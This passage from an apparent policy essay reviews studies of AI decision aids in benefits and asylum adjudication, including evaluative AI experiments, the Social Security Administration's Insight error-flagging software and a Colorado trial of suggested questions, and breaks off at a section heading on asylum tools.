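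Suppose the examiner in Thomas Hale's disability claim thinks he can do light work. The tool would list the evidence for that finding: the agency doctor's estimate that he can stand for six hours, his normal gait, and his Saturdays in his brother's shop. It would also list his own doctor's two-hour limit on standing as evidence against it. The examiner could then see the evidence for and against sedentary work before deciding which doctor to believe.

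The skin-lesion tool can remove four diagnoses and still leave the doctor with a choice, but Hale's examiner has only two possible findings, so removing the less likely one would amount to recommending the other. Tools for many legal decisions would therefore have to omit the part of Miller's design that narrows the options and show only the two lists of evidence.

Miller also limits his approach to medium- and high-stakes decisions for which a person is accountable, and which come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. Benefits decisions have the stakes and accountability he describes, but they are not rare. Hale's examiner must answer for a decision that could support him for the rest of his life, and she has a queue of other claims. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may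 ignore evidence too, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce the mental effort of deciding.

### Guessing the price of a house

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 302 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. For each of 12 houses, participants saw six facts, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. The researchers chose six houses for which the model's prediction was right and six for which it was wrong, but did not tell participants about this split.

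The software expressed its evidence as numbers. For each fact, it calculated a weight of evidence:

weight = log (how often the fact appears when the option is true ÷ how often it appears when the option is false)

Hale's claim can illustrate this, with invented figures. Suppose doctors record a normal gait for 60 per cent of claimants who can do light work and 20 per cent of those who cannot. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm, which is the fact's weight, is about 1.1, so a normal gait supports a finding that Hale can do light work. Suppose also that treating doctors set a two-hour limit on standing for 10 per cent of claimants who can do light work and 40 per cent of those who cannot. That ratio is 0.25 and the weight is about −1.4. If the two facts are independent, the weights add up to −0.3, which is slightly against a finding of light work.

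Le and colleagues showed one group the model's prediction and the weights behind it. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction, so they did not know which price the evidence was about. A third group, which used Miller's approach, saw the weights for low, medium and high prices but no prediction.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right | Brier score |
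|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for an unnamed prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for every option | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

The Brier score measures the squared gap between the probability a person gives and the truth, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an answer that turns out to be right scores 0.04 on that question.

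People who saw evidence for every option agreed with far fewer of the model's wrong predictions and slightly fewer of its right ones. They were more sceptical of the model overall, but also better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. Participants who saw the prediction agreed with it 82 per cent of the time when it was right and 74 per cent when it was wrong, a difference of 8 points. With evidence for every option, the difference was 22 points. The people who saw this evidence took about as long as everybody else.

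These are the most favourable results for evaluative AI, though Miller helped test his own proposal. In a separate experiment, 95 other participants explained their choices in writing. Those shown evidence for every option mentioned the software's evidence more often than the other groups did. Some of them noticed that the evidence for two prices was about equally strong, an uncertainty that a single prediction would have hidden.

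For one house, however, the weights for a medium price were all positive and there was strong evidence against a high price. The house was in the high bracket, but every participant who saw this evidence chose medium. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". If the options start out equally likely, the model predicts the option with the largest total weight, so anyone who compares the totals can recover the recommendation that the designers left out.

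The benefit also depends on how often the model is right, and few agencies would buy one that was wrong half the time. If the error rates in the table stayed the same with a model that was right in 90 of 100 cases, people who saw its prediction would follow about 7 of its 10 wrong answers and reject 16 of its 90 right ones, making at least 23 mistakes. People with evidence for every option would follow 5 wrong answers and reject 22 right ones, making at least 27. The two designs would lead to the same number of mistakes if the model was right about 76 per cent of the time, assuming that people who rejected a wrong prediction always found the right answer. These estimates are rough because people would probably trust a more accurate model more.

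### A less encouraging test

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no improvement in accuracy. He gave 375 participants in Germany 20 facts about each of four people, such as their education, their health and whether they ate meat. Participants estimated the probability that each person's net income was above the median, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Kornowicz set only four tasks and paid well for each because Miller intended evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with something at stake.

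One group had no software. Other groups saw a recommended probability, the evidence for and against a high income, or both. An "evaluative AI" group instead had two buttons that opened the evidence. The model put 15 of the 20 individuals in the study on the correct side of the median.

Participants who saw only the recommendation had the best average Brier score, 0.173. Those who saw only the evidence scored 0.185, people working alone scored 0.200, and people with both the recommendation and the evidence scored 0.201. The evaluative AI group came last at 0.230; answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25. Differences of this size could be chance (p = 0.154), partly because four estimates measure a person's accuracy only roughly, but the results show no sign that the evidence helped.

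The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Le and colleagues found their largest effect in how often people followed the model when it was wrong, which Kornowicz did not report. Kornowicz's model was also right in 75 per cent of cases, and Le and colleagues' error rates would predict no difference between the two designs at close to that accuracy. Le and colleagues also displayed the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's evaluative AI group had to ask for it.

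Of the 91 participants with buttons for opening the evidence, 57 opened the evidence on both sides in all four rounds, and the other 34 did not always do so. Those who opened it usually looked at both sides within a few seconds. People who saw the evidence from the start took about 56 seconds for each estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation.

In Kornowicz's study, participants were asked afterwards how they had decided. Those without software mentioned 3.1 of the individuals' characteristics on average, those given a recommendation mentioned 2.0, and the evaluative AI group, who saw evidence but no recommendation, mentioned 1.6. This is his most worrying result for supporters of tools that surface evidence. He suggests that people with any form of AI may have handed over some of their thinking to it. Another possibility is that people who had used a list of evidence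 wrote "I looked at the AI's arguments" instead of naming the facts in it.

### Two opposing explanations

Clinicians might use evidence better than members of the public, because they know what to look for. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2025) asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to look for vertebral fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. The clinicians first made each diagnosis alone, then saw two activation maps, which highlight the areas of an image that influence a model's classification. One map supported a diagnosis of fracture and the other supported a diagnosis of no fracture.

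Cabitza and colleagues call this "Judicial AI" because the clinician hears both sides and then rules. Accuracy rose by 0.24 overall, and experienced clinicians improved significantly on complex cases. Confidence also rose, especially in complex diagnoses. Less experienced clinicians benefited less, and the researchers suspect that the two maps may have overloaded them.

The design cannot show whether leaving out the recommendation made the difference, because every clinician looked at every X-ray twice and a second look may help on its own. The study also did not compare the opposing maps with a single recommended diagnosis. Fregosi and Cabitza describe an experiment that would make this comparison in a content-classification task, but they give only the results they expect. Experience may also matter in benefits offices. If the X-ray result carries over, two opposing arguments would help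 new examiners least, although they have the most to gain from help with difficult files.

### Measuring how much evidence is enough

Accuracy can stay the same while the mistakes fall on different people. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates two things that accuracy combines: how well a person tells true cases from false ones (sensitivity, or d′) and how much evidence she needs before saying yes (her evidence threshold, or c).

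Suppose Anna and Ben decide whether benefit claimants have committed fraud. Anna correctly finds fraud in 80 per cent of the cases where it happened (her hit rate) and wrongly finds it in 20 per cent of the cases where it did not (her false alarm rate). Ben has 90 per cent hits and 34 per cent false alarms. To compare them, one converts each percentage to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below 0, 80 per cent lies below 0.84 and 20 per cent lies below −0.84. The two measures are then:

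d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Anna's d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68, and her c is 0, so she leans neither way. Ben's z-scores are 1.28 and −0.41, which give him a d′ of 1.69 and a c of about −0.43. He is about as good as Anna at recognising fraud, but he needs less evidence to conclude that it occurred. If his c had been positive, he would have needed more evidence than Anna.

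If half the claimants had committed fraud, Anna would decide 80 per cent of the cases correctly and Ben 78 per cent, so an agency that looked only at accuracy would hardly notice a difference. But Ben would wrongly find against 34 of every 100 honest claimants, compared with 20 for Anna. If fraud were rarer, more of the claimants would be honest, and Ben would wrongly find against more of them. Among 1,000 claimants of whom 100 had committed fraud, he would catch ten more guilty people than Anna and wrongly find against 126 more honest ones (306 instead of 180).

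The effect of a lower threshold for "yes" on a claimant depends on the question being decided. In a fraud inquiry, it leads to more wrongful findings against people. If the examiner is deciding whether to award Hale's benefit, it makes a wrongful denial less likely and a wrongful award more likely.

### The same accuracy with a different threshold

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to test whether a recommendation changes how much evidence people require. They recruited 320 people in the UK and kept 290 after exclusions. For each set of 16 words, participants judged whether a particular theme was present. The sets included words that suggested a theme that was not there, so people could wrongly report a theme as well as miss one.

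Each person did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it. The researchers took the advice from answers they had generated in advance with the language model GPT-4 and calibrated to be right 70 per cent of the time. Everyone worked on the same material, but Benk and Miller varied the help at random.

| Help with the puzzle | Change in threshold compared with no help | p-value |
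|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

All three groups that saw a recommendation required less evidence before saying that a theme was present. This shift was largest in the group that also saw an explanation of the recommendation. The group that also had tools for exploring other interpretations shifted about as much as the group that saw only a recommendation. An agency whose software recommends "deny" should not assume that adding a "view evidence" button will cancel the recommendation's effect.

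Neither overall accuracy, measured by Brier scores, nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Sensitivity improved in every group between training and testing, most of all in the evidence-only group. People who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, lowered their thresholds between the two stages, while people with only evidence or no help did not. The evidence-only group took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

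Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias" and that people keep a more stable standard when they see only the evidence. They illustrate the danger with two equally accurate forensic analysts who search digital files for suspects. If one has come to accept weaker evidence of a match, she will make more false accusations.

### How secure is the conclusion?

The experiment gives good evidence that recommendations moved people's thresholds. It gives weaker evidence that showing people only the evidence avoids this, because Benk and Miller compare the evidence-only group with the group that had no help. The evidence-only group's threshold also fell, by 0.09. With a standard error of 0.06, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.21 to a rise of 0.03, a range that includes the fall of 0.19 they found for a plain recommendation.

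If the groups were about the same size, the reported figures imply a standard error of roughly 0.06 for the difference between any two of them. The thresholds of the evidence-only and recommendation-only groups differed by 0.10, which could well be chance. The evidence-only group differed by 0.25 from the group whose recommendation came with an explanation, which is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment therefore gives stronger support for avoiding explained recommendations than for choosing evidence over a plain recommendation.

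Participants also began from an unusually cautious position. The baseline threshold in Benk and Miller's model was 1.16, whereas Anna's was 0. Someone with a threshold of 1.16 and a d′ of 1 would spot about 25 per cent of the real themes and wrongly see a theme in about 5 per cent of the other puzzles. If the recommendation lowered her threshold by 0.34, those figures would rise to about 37 and 9 per cent. If half the puzzles contained a theme and both mistakes mattered equally, the ideal threshold would be 0, so the recommendation would have moved her closer to it. Calling the shift a "bias" is therefore misleading unless one knows where people should have set their thresholds.

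In a criminal or fraud case, the law may require that caution. A judge who requires strong evidence of guilt is not wrong to miss some guilty people, and software that moves her toward 0 weakens a protection for the innocent. Whether a shift is harmful depends on the standard of proof, and a word puzzle has no such standard.

A lower c does not necessarily mean that people accepted weaker evidence in every puzzle. Suppose the same cautious person copies the aid's answer in one puzzle out of five and otherwise decides as before. If the aid answers yes for 70 per cent of real themes and 30 per cent of false ones, her measured threshold falls by about 0.31, while her d′ drops only from 1 to 0.9. That fall in threshold is close to the largest shift in the experiment, even though her own standard has not changed. In claims decisions, the two explanations call for different remedies. An examiner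 who has become too easily satisfied needs reminding of the standard of proof, but one who copies the aid's answer in some cases needs a reason to open those files.

The direction of the shift could also depend on the advice. People who rarely say yes will say it more often if they copy an aid that recommends yes more often than they would choose it. Copying an aid that mostly recommended "no theme" might have raised the threshold for saying yes. Benk and Miller's result therefore does not imply that a tool that usually recommends denial would make examiners more willing to award benefits.

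Benk and Miller report that people with more knowledge of the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in threshold, and infer that experts are as susceptible to the effect as novices. But these experts were members of the public who knew more about the puzzles, and Benk and Miller call for studies with expert populations. Knowledgeable people could also start with the same threshold as everyone else and still be swayed less by a recommendation. An immigration judge has legal training, writes reasons and may be reversed by a higher court, and any of these could strengthen or weaken the effect.

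Twenty puzzles is also a small number for measuring a threshold. If five of the ten test puzzles contained a theme, a person's hit rate could only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent, and the z-score for 0 or 100 per cent is infinite, so researchers must adjust those results before using them. Averaging over 290 people helps, and the shifts for the recommendation groups are unlikely to be noise. But people who do twenty puzzles in about half an hour may not treat advice the way an examiner does after a year of seeing the same software be right or wrong.

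The puzzles are also relevant to Albright's theory of shared blame. Participants' thresholds moved even though nobody outside the experiment would blame them for missing a theme in a list of words, so a recommendation can change decisions without the threat of public blame. Saving effort is a more likely motive here, since people with a plain recommendation took about 60 per cent as long to decide as the evidence-only group. An adjudicator with a full caseload has the same reason to save effort, and may also fear blame.

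## What do error flags and suggested questions do to an adjudicator's work?

Staff at government agencies have handled real claims using software that flags errors or suggests questions but does not recommend an outcome. The US Social Security Administration has used error-flagging software called Insight since 2017. Colorado's labour department has run a randomised trial of software that suggests questions to ask in unemployment claims.

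### How Insight checks a decision

Kurt Glaze, a Social Security lawyer with an interest in computer science, proposed Insight to the agency's appeals office in 2015. It checks the written decision in a disability case. When a staff member clicks a button, the software extracts the findings and reasons from the text. Glaze and colleagues explain that this is easier than with most legal writing, because the agency's templates put the findings in a fixed order, with a prompt for each of the five steps. The software then retrieves data the agency holds about the claimant, such as date of birth and earlier claims, and runs about 30 checks on the combined information. Some checks use fixed rules and others use machine learning. An alert appears for each possible problem, with a link to the relevant policy.

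Suppose the state agency has twice refused Thomas Hale's disability claim and he has gone to a hearing. The judge believes Hale's doctor, who says he can stand for only two hours, but the judge misreads Hale's year of birth. She tells a staff writer to find him fit only for sedentary work and to deny the claim under the Grid Rule for people aged 45 to 49. The writer drafts the decision and runs Insight, which extracts the capacity finding, the rule and the result from the draft and gets Hale's date of birth from the case system. It calculates that he was 50 when he says his disability began and is 52 now. Neither age fits the rule, so Insight shows an alert.

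The alert shows only that two pieces of information conflict. If the judge cited the wrong rule, Hale is disabled under the correct rule for a 52-year-old, and the denial becomes an award. If the writer typed "sedentary" where the judge meant "light", the finding changes and the denial stands under a different rule. If the agency recorded Hale's birthday wrongly and he is really 48, the draft was correct. Someone has to find out which error occurred, which is a practical reason for Insight not to prescribe a remedy. Its designers also made it a principle that Insight does not decide any element of a case, and staff see an on-screen reminder to treat an alert as a starting point for their own analysis.

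Glaze and colleagues do not describe Insight comparing the decision with the medical evidence. They write that tools of this kind would need the same information as people to match their accuracy. The draft could pass every check even if the judge had rejected the opinion of Hale's doctor for a poor reason, found that Hale could stand for six hours, and applied the right rule to that finding.

### Who sees the flag?

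In a hearing office, a decision writer, rather than the judge, usually runs Insight. The flag appears before the agency issues the decision, so correcting an error takes some rewriting but spares the claimant an appeal. The writer has no authority to turn a denial into an award, so if she finds the age error in Hale's draft, she should take the draft back to the judge. The judge's discretion therefore depends partly on which alerts the writer thinks are worth raising.

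The appeals office uses the same software on decisions that judges have already issued. An analyst reads the decision, considers any alerts, and recommends that the agency affirm, modify or reverse it, or send it back to the judge. An appeals judge or appeals officer then decides. By then the analyst, rather than the software, has turned the alert into a recommended outcome. The appeals judge may see "send back: wrong age rule" without having looked for the error herself.

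Appeals judges and officers can run Insight too, but in the first five months after the whole appeals office got access, these adjudicators used it about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 60 per cent for analysts. Studies of software recommendations cannot establish how far appeals judges defer to their analysts. But if an agency chooses flags to avoid giving adjudicators recommendations, its own procedures may still give them recommendations through analysts.

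### A prediction that adjudicators did not see

The same appeals office also built the model, described earlier, that estimated each claim's probability of an award. The office used the estimates to order the queue but did not show them to adjudicators. The model used naive Bayes, which starts from the general rate of awards and adjusts it for each characteristic of the claim. Suppose 3 per cent of claims end in an award, and one characteristic is four times as common among awarded claims as among the rest. For a claim with that characteristic, the odds of an award rise from 3:97 to 12:97, a probability of about 11 per cent. A second characteristic, three times as common among awarded claims, raises the probability to about 27 per cent.

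The method is "naive" because it treats every characteristic as independent. If two characteristics largely record the same fact, the model counts that fact twice and the estimate comes out too high. This may be one reason the agency's model overpredicted awards, though Glaze and colleagues do not give a cause. The model used only data from the case management systems, not the medical records.

The agency's decision to withhold the estimates from adjudicators looks wise because the model overpredicted awards. At the rates given earlier, at least 70 of every 100 claims that the model marked as likely awards would not have ended in a fully favourable decision. If adjudicators had seen "likely award" on those files, they might have required less evidence, as participants did when given recommendations in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. The agency used the estimates only to order claims, so the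 direct harm from a wrong estimate was that another claimant waited longer.

Long waits harm claimants, however. Pending disability hearings rose from about 281,000 to 358,000 in the year to September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000*. A claimant whose case a model rates as weak may wait months longer because cases rated as strong go first, although no adjudicator has yet considered any of them.

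How a file reaches an adjudicator can reveal a hidden score, as can its place in a queue. The Social Security Administration's undated AI inventory lists a model called PATH, which identifies cases likely to succeed at a hearing and refers them to judges or senior adjudicators for prioritised review.

The inventory also lists models that select decisions for quality review because those decisions are likely to be wrong. Insight's flags are different because each identifies a particular problem. If a model selects an award because it is probably a mistake, the reviewer can infer that the obvious alternative is a denial, even if the screen doesn't show one. A flag on a whole decision is therefore closer to a recommendation than a flag on one sentence is.

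### What the agency's own studies found

Most of the evidence on Insight comes from the agency itself. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) reviewed two studies from the agency's appeals office. The larger one covered about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which every analyst could use Insight. Analysts who used it recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Their cases took 4.7 fewer days to process, and adjudicators returned 12.6 per cent of them for more work because of quality problems, compared with 21.5 per cent of cases handled without Insight.

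If the software caused these differences, its effect is substantial. But analysts chose whether to use it, and those who did may already have been more careful or more at ease with computers. They may also have used it on different kinds of cases, because Insight did not work on dismissals or partially favourable decisions at the time, and an analyst in a hurry could have skipped it on a file that already looked difficult. Giving Insight to a random group of analysts and withholding it from the others for a few months could have separated the software's effect from these other explanations.

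The number of errors is also hard to interpret. An analyst who sees an alert may find a mistake she would have missed, or she may record a trivial one because the software flagged it. Both raise the average number of errors recorded from 0.7 towards 0.9. In the audit's survey, 49 users commented that the flags were not material to their review.

The second study examined two of the roughly 30 flags and found that each had a precision greater than 86 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that identify a real error, so at 86 per cent, 14 alerts in every 100 are false. It does not measure how many errors the software missed. Suppose 200 decisions contain a particular error and Insight produces 100 alerts for it, of which 86 are right. Precision is 86 per cent, but 114 of the 200 errors have no alert. An adjudicator's risk of an error of omission depends on how many errors the software misses,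 which the audit does not report.

The evidence from hearing offices is weaker still. The agency wanted Insight to catch errors in drafts so that the appeals office would send fewer cases back. Between April and August 2018, hearing staff ran it 6,636 times. The agency counted the flags that appeared but did not compare drafts written with and without Insight, or track whether fewer cases came back. The auditors therefore could not determine whether the software had improved decisions. By February 2019, the agency had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight. It told the auditors that month that the software could not guarantee fewer returned cases, because many other factors affect them.

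The auditors also surveyed 633 staff with access to Insight. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used it. About 74 per cent of these users found its flags useful and 80 per cent found them accurate. They were less sure that it saved time, and the answers differed between the two offices.

| Effect on processing time | Appeals office users | Hearing office users |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 75 | 7 |
| No change | 66 | 32 |
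| Slower | 15 | 16 |
| Other answer | 48 | 15 |

One user's comment suggests a reason. Insight gives most of its feedback after someone has written the decision, so acting on a flag means rewriting part of it. An appeals analyst has no draft to rewrite and can cite the error in her recommendation. Only 70 hearing staff answered the question, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, but the pattern fits the difference between the two jobs.

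The audit found that the agency's policy office, which is responsible for keeping its policies consistent, had never reviewed the flags. Experts in the appeals office had assembled them. One user reported that Insight flagged an error in a finding about capacity even though the decision followed the appeals office's own feedback. A flag based on a mistaken reading of policy would spread that mistake to every office that used the software, and a writer whose draft was correct might change it to remove the alert. The agency agreed to have the policy office check the flags and to develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals.

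Three years later, Glaze and colleagues wrote that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and returned cases were still limited. They argue that Insight has brought significant improvements over humans working alone, but Glaze created the software, and co-author Gerald Ray helped run the appeals office that developed it. These ties make their chapter weaker evidence of Insight's effectiveness, though it is still a good source on how the software works.

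### Insight in 2026

The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) describes Insight as being used in hearings and at the Appeals Council, eight years after the first pilot. The agency told the academy's task force that it might use generative AI to help write disability decisions. If it did, one program could draft a decision and another could check it, so the judge would see text that no person had written or corrected.

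The documents that Insight checks are also changing. El Cronista reports that in October 2026 the agency began replacing several decision documents with one short notice in some fully favourable cases. The notice gives the date the disability began and the reason for the award, while a separate "Decisional Worksheet" holds the detail. According to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026), the agency did not specify in its announcement which types of decision the change covers.

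Neither article mentions Insight, but the change could affect it. The software relies on long, predictable templates, and hearing offices first made its use compulsory for fully favourable decisions. The checks could run on the worksheet instead if it keeps the old sequence of findings, though there will be less text to check for contradictions if it contains less reasoning.

### Suggested questions in Colorado

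A suggested question reaches an adjudicator earlier than a flag on a finished draft, before she has all the facts. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool that suggests questions with Colorado's Department of Labor and Employment, which decides the state's unemployment claims. In general, a worker qualifies if she earned enough beforehand and lost her job through no fault of her own. When the worker and her employer disagree about why she left, the adjudicator sends one or both of them written questions.

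The researchers watched adjudicators at work and found that many kept their own banks of questions, often in a spreadsheet. These adjudicators searched for a suitable question, pasted it into the case system and edited it to fit the claim. New staff took a long time to learn which questions to ask.

The tool's first language model read the worker's claim and the employer's reply and suggested topics, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator chose among these and could type her own instructions. A second model then drafted questions, which she could edit, delete or add to. The researchers took past questions from adjudicators whom managers had identified as among the most experienced, used another model to tidy up the writing, and trained the tool's models on the result. Everything ran on the department's own secure system, so the researchers used small models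 that it could host.

Eight adjudicators each handled about ten past claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, with the starting condition chosen at random. All 200 claims involved a worker who had quit. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This should have produced 800 drafts, but the total was 788 because one adjudicator was promoted and did not finish.

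Six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated which draft would be better to send to a real person on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. Some of their 1,598 comparisons included the questions the department had originally sent and drafts straight from the model.

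The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). Slightly more drafts took under two minutes with the tool, but those were for claims that needed little work. In difficult cases, adjudicators spent less time writing but used the time they saved to edit the model's questions.

Adjudicators sent questions for 87 per cent of claims both with and without the tool. When they did, they sent an average of 4.3 per claim with the tool and 3.8 without it (p = 0.002). Over 1,000 claims, this would mean roughly 435 extra questions for workers and employers to answer. These might be worthwhile if they avoided a second round of letters, but Magesh and colleagues did not measure how many rounds each claim needed. The reviewers showed no clear preference for drafts written with the tool (p = 0.37).

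The tool had no measurable overall effect on speed or quality, but all eight adjudicators called it very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly, although only half thought it saved them time. A satisfaction survey alone could therefore have led a department to buy it.

The tool may still have an effect, since the study had only eight participants and they may have carried lessons from one week to the next. An adjudicator who saw the model's suggested question about unsafe staffing levels in the first week could remember to ask it without help in the second. That would improve the drafts written without the tool and hide some of its benefit.

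The two adjudicators who reported that the tool "often" helped them find topics they might have missed did seem to benefit. They asked roughly 1.1 more questions per draft when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred those drafts to the ones the two wrote alone (p < 0.001, from 96 comparisons). Reviewers had rated the drafts they wrote alone below their colleagues', but this gap disappeared when they used the tool.

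Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may help less experienced staff and make adjudicators more consistent. But they identified the less experienced staff from a survey taken after the trial, not from records of experience. All the comparisons also depend on the same two people, so the small p-value gives little assurance that a third person would benefit. Greater consistency would not prove better judgement either, since adjudicators can become more alike by accepting the same suggestions. The result is a good reason to run a trial with new recruits.

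### Why old questionnaires are a misleading baseline

The reviewers tended to prefer the model's unedited drafts to the questions the department had sent when the claims were live. If a simpler test had produced only that result, an agency could have drawn a much more favourable conclusion, and a vendor could have presented the tool as an improvement on current practice.

The questions that adjudicators wrote during the trial without the model's help also did better than the old questions.

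| Drafts compared | Reviewers' preference | Comparisons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool and adjudicator alone | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Model alone and original questions | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator alone and original questions | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
| Adjudicator with tool and model alone | Adjudicator with tool | 202 | below 0.001 |

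Most or all of the apparent improvement could have come from the conditions of the trial. The participants had no backlog, and the trial's software put the relevant facts on one screen. They may have been better than average, since the department chose them. They also knew that researchers were studying them, which can make people take more care (the Hawthorne effect). The original adjudicators had none of these advantages, so comparing the model's work with theirs attributes the effect of all these advantages to the software.

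Magesh and colleagues write that the model "significantly outperformed" the historical questions, but that comparison has a p-value of 0.1, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The improvement by adjudicators working alone is significant by that standard.

The historical comparison still has some value because real adjudicators work under pressure. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment claims that states paid on time fell from 90 to 52 per cent. Magesh and colleagues argue that the tool would probably improve quality in such conditions, especially when agencies hire many inexperienced people at once. That is plausible, since a tired adjudicator with 60 claims waiting might send worse questions than the model would draft. But a tired adjudicator may also edit the model's drafts less carefully, and no adjudicator in the trial worked under those conditions.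 Testing the argument would require a trial that assigns the tool at random on live claims during a busy period.

The trial also ended before anyone answered the questions or any adjudicator decided a claim. More questions may bring out a decisive fact, or they may confuse a claimant into giving a damaging answer. The researchers leave time to decision and appeal rates to future work. Their results therefore cannot establish whether suggested questions make decisions more accurate, or make adjudicators more or less willing to award benefits.

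### Do these tools leave discretion intact?

Adjudicators formally keep their discretion when they use these tools. A Colorado adjudicator can delete every suggested question, and a Social Security judge can issue a decision with an alert still showing. Magesh and colleagues also have some evidence that adjudicators use this freedom. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time, and reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the raw ones. The researchers report finding no sign of automation bias.

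The editing data support a narrower conclusion, that most adjudicators did not simply press "accept". They discarded the model's text altogether in only 1 per cent of the drafts they wrote with the tool, so nearly all drafts started from its suggestions. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that adjudicators did not distrust the software. But it also fits the worry that the software determines what adjudicators ask about. Suppose a woman quits because her manager kept changing her shifts, and mentions in passing that she was caring for her sick father, which could entitle her to benefits. If the model suggests three questions about shifts, the adjudicator may improve all three, and so count as an active user in the editing data, without ever asking about the father.

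How often this happens is a matter of conjecture. Half of the participants thought the tool had often or sometimes found topics they might have missed, which is also an influence on the agenda, but a welcome one. To measure harmful influence, researchers could remove an important topic from the suggestions in some claims and count how many adjudicators still asked about it. Skitka's flight simulator study tested for errors of omission in this way, by leaving out prompts, but the Colorado trial did not.

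Adjudicators have less discretion when the questions are compulsory. Examiners in state disability offices must use eCAT, a questionnaire that leads them through the five steps and turns their answers into the official explanation of the decision. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that such software can limit the lines of reasoning open to an examiner more than the regulations do. If eCAT has no place for an argument, it does not reach the record, and a court reviewing the case cannot tell that it is missing.

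Talbert's main example is a change in version 9.0 of eCAT that stopped examiners from inadvertently using one of the Grid Rules to direct a decision. The agency changed the software without amending the regulation. This is good evidence that a questionnaire can control reasoning as well as prompt it, but it doesn't show that examiners lost a legitimate option, because the agency said it aimed to prevent a mistake and Talbert gives no figures on whether outcomes changed. The Colorado tool restricted its users much less, because they could type any topic they liked.

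Error flags may lead people to stop looking for problems that the software does not check. In the 2019 audit, one Insight user reported finding several legal errors in a decision that had no alert for them. His report shows that the software has gaps, but not that it makes people less watchful, because he noticed the errors anyway. The higher error count among Insight users is weak evidence against a large loss of attention, but it does not rule one out. If flags led analysts to record 0.4 extra errors per case, and overconfidence led them to miss 0.2 that they would otherwise have found, the count would still rise from 0.7 to 0.9.

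The errors that analysts missed might also be more serious than the additional ones they caught. A computer can detect a wrong age category more easily than an unfair reason for disbelieving a claimant. An analyst who spends time on the first kind of error has less time for the second. The audit's figures do not separate errors by kind, so they do not show whether this happened.

Making checks compulsory for only one result could also bias decisions. In 2018, hearing offices required writers to run Insight on fully favourable decisions but not on denials, though they planned to add those. At that point, an award could lead to an alert and some rewriting when an equally flawed denial would not. The extra work was probably too small to change many judges' decisions, especially since writers did it, but nobody appears to have tested this.

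Flags could affect discretion most if managers began to count them. The Social Security Administration describes Insight's data on the content and quality of hearing decisions as useful for workload analysis, predictive models and fraud detection. After the 2018 rollout, the agency planned to record how often staff changed a decision in response to a flag. The appeals office already had numerical productivity targets, and its output per staff member rose from 94 cases in 2009 to 161 in 2017.

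Suppose a hearing office ranks its writers by the number of alerts left on their drafts. The writer with Hale's case sees that the age rule does not match his date of birth. She could take the problem back to the judge, who might have to change the result. Or she could change "sedentary" to "light" and cite the matching rule for a man of 52. That would clear the alert, keep the denial and make the draft internally consistent, but the draft would contradict the medical opinion that the judge believed. The judge might catch the change on review, or she might take the absence of alerts to mean that nothing needs her attention.

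There is no evidence that anyone at Social Security has done this, and counting flags can also be useful. The appeals office used its earlier data on errors to find unclear policies and improve training, and it concluded that nearly all the mistakes were inadvertent. Glaze and colleagues suggest that when agencies log what staff do in their software, managers could promise not to use the data to evaluate performance. Without such a promise, a writer may treat an alert as an instruction, even though the software lets her decide how to fix the problem.

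## Can search results and summaries steer a decision without recommending one?

Error flags and suggested questions leave the adjudicator to read the evidence herself. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses AI to help with that reading. One of its tools summarises the claimant's interview, and another searches and summarises official information about the claimant's country. Neither recommends granting or refusing asylum, but either could steer a caseworker by leaving something out, like the one-sided summary of Thomas Hale's disability file.

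### What the asylum tools produce

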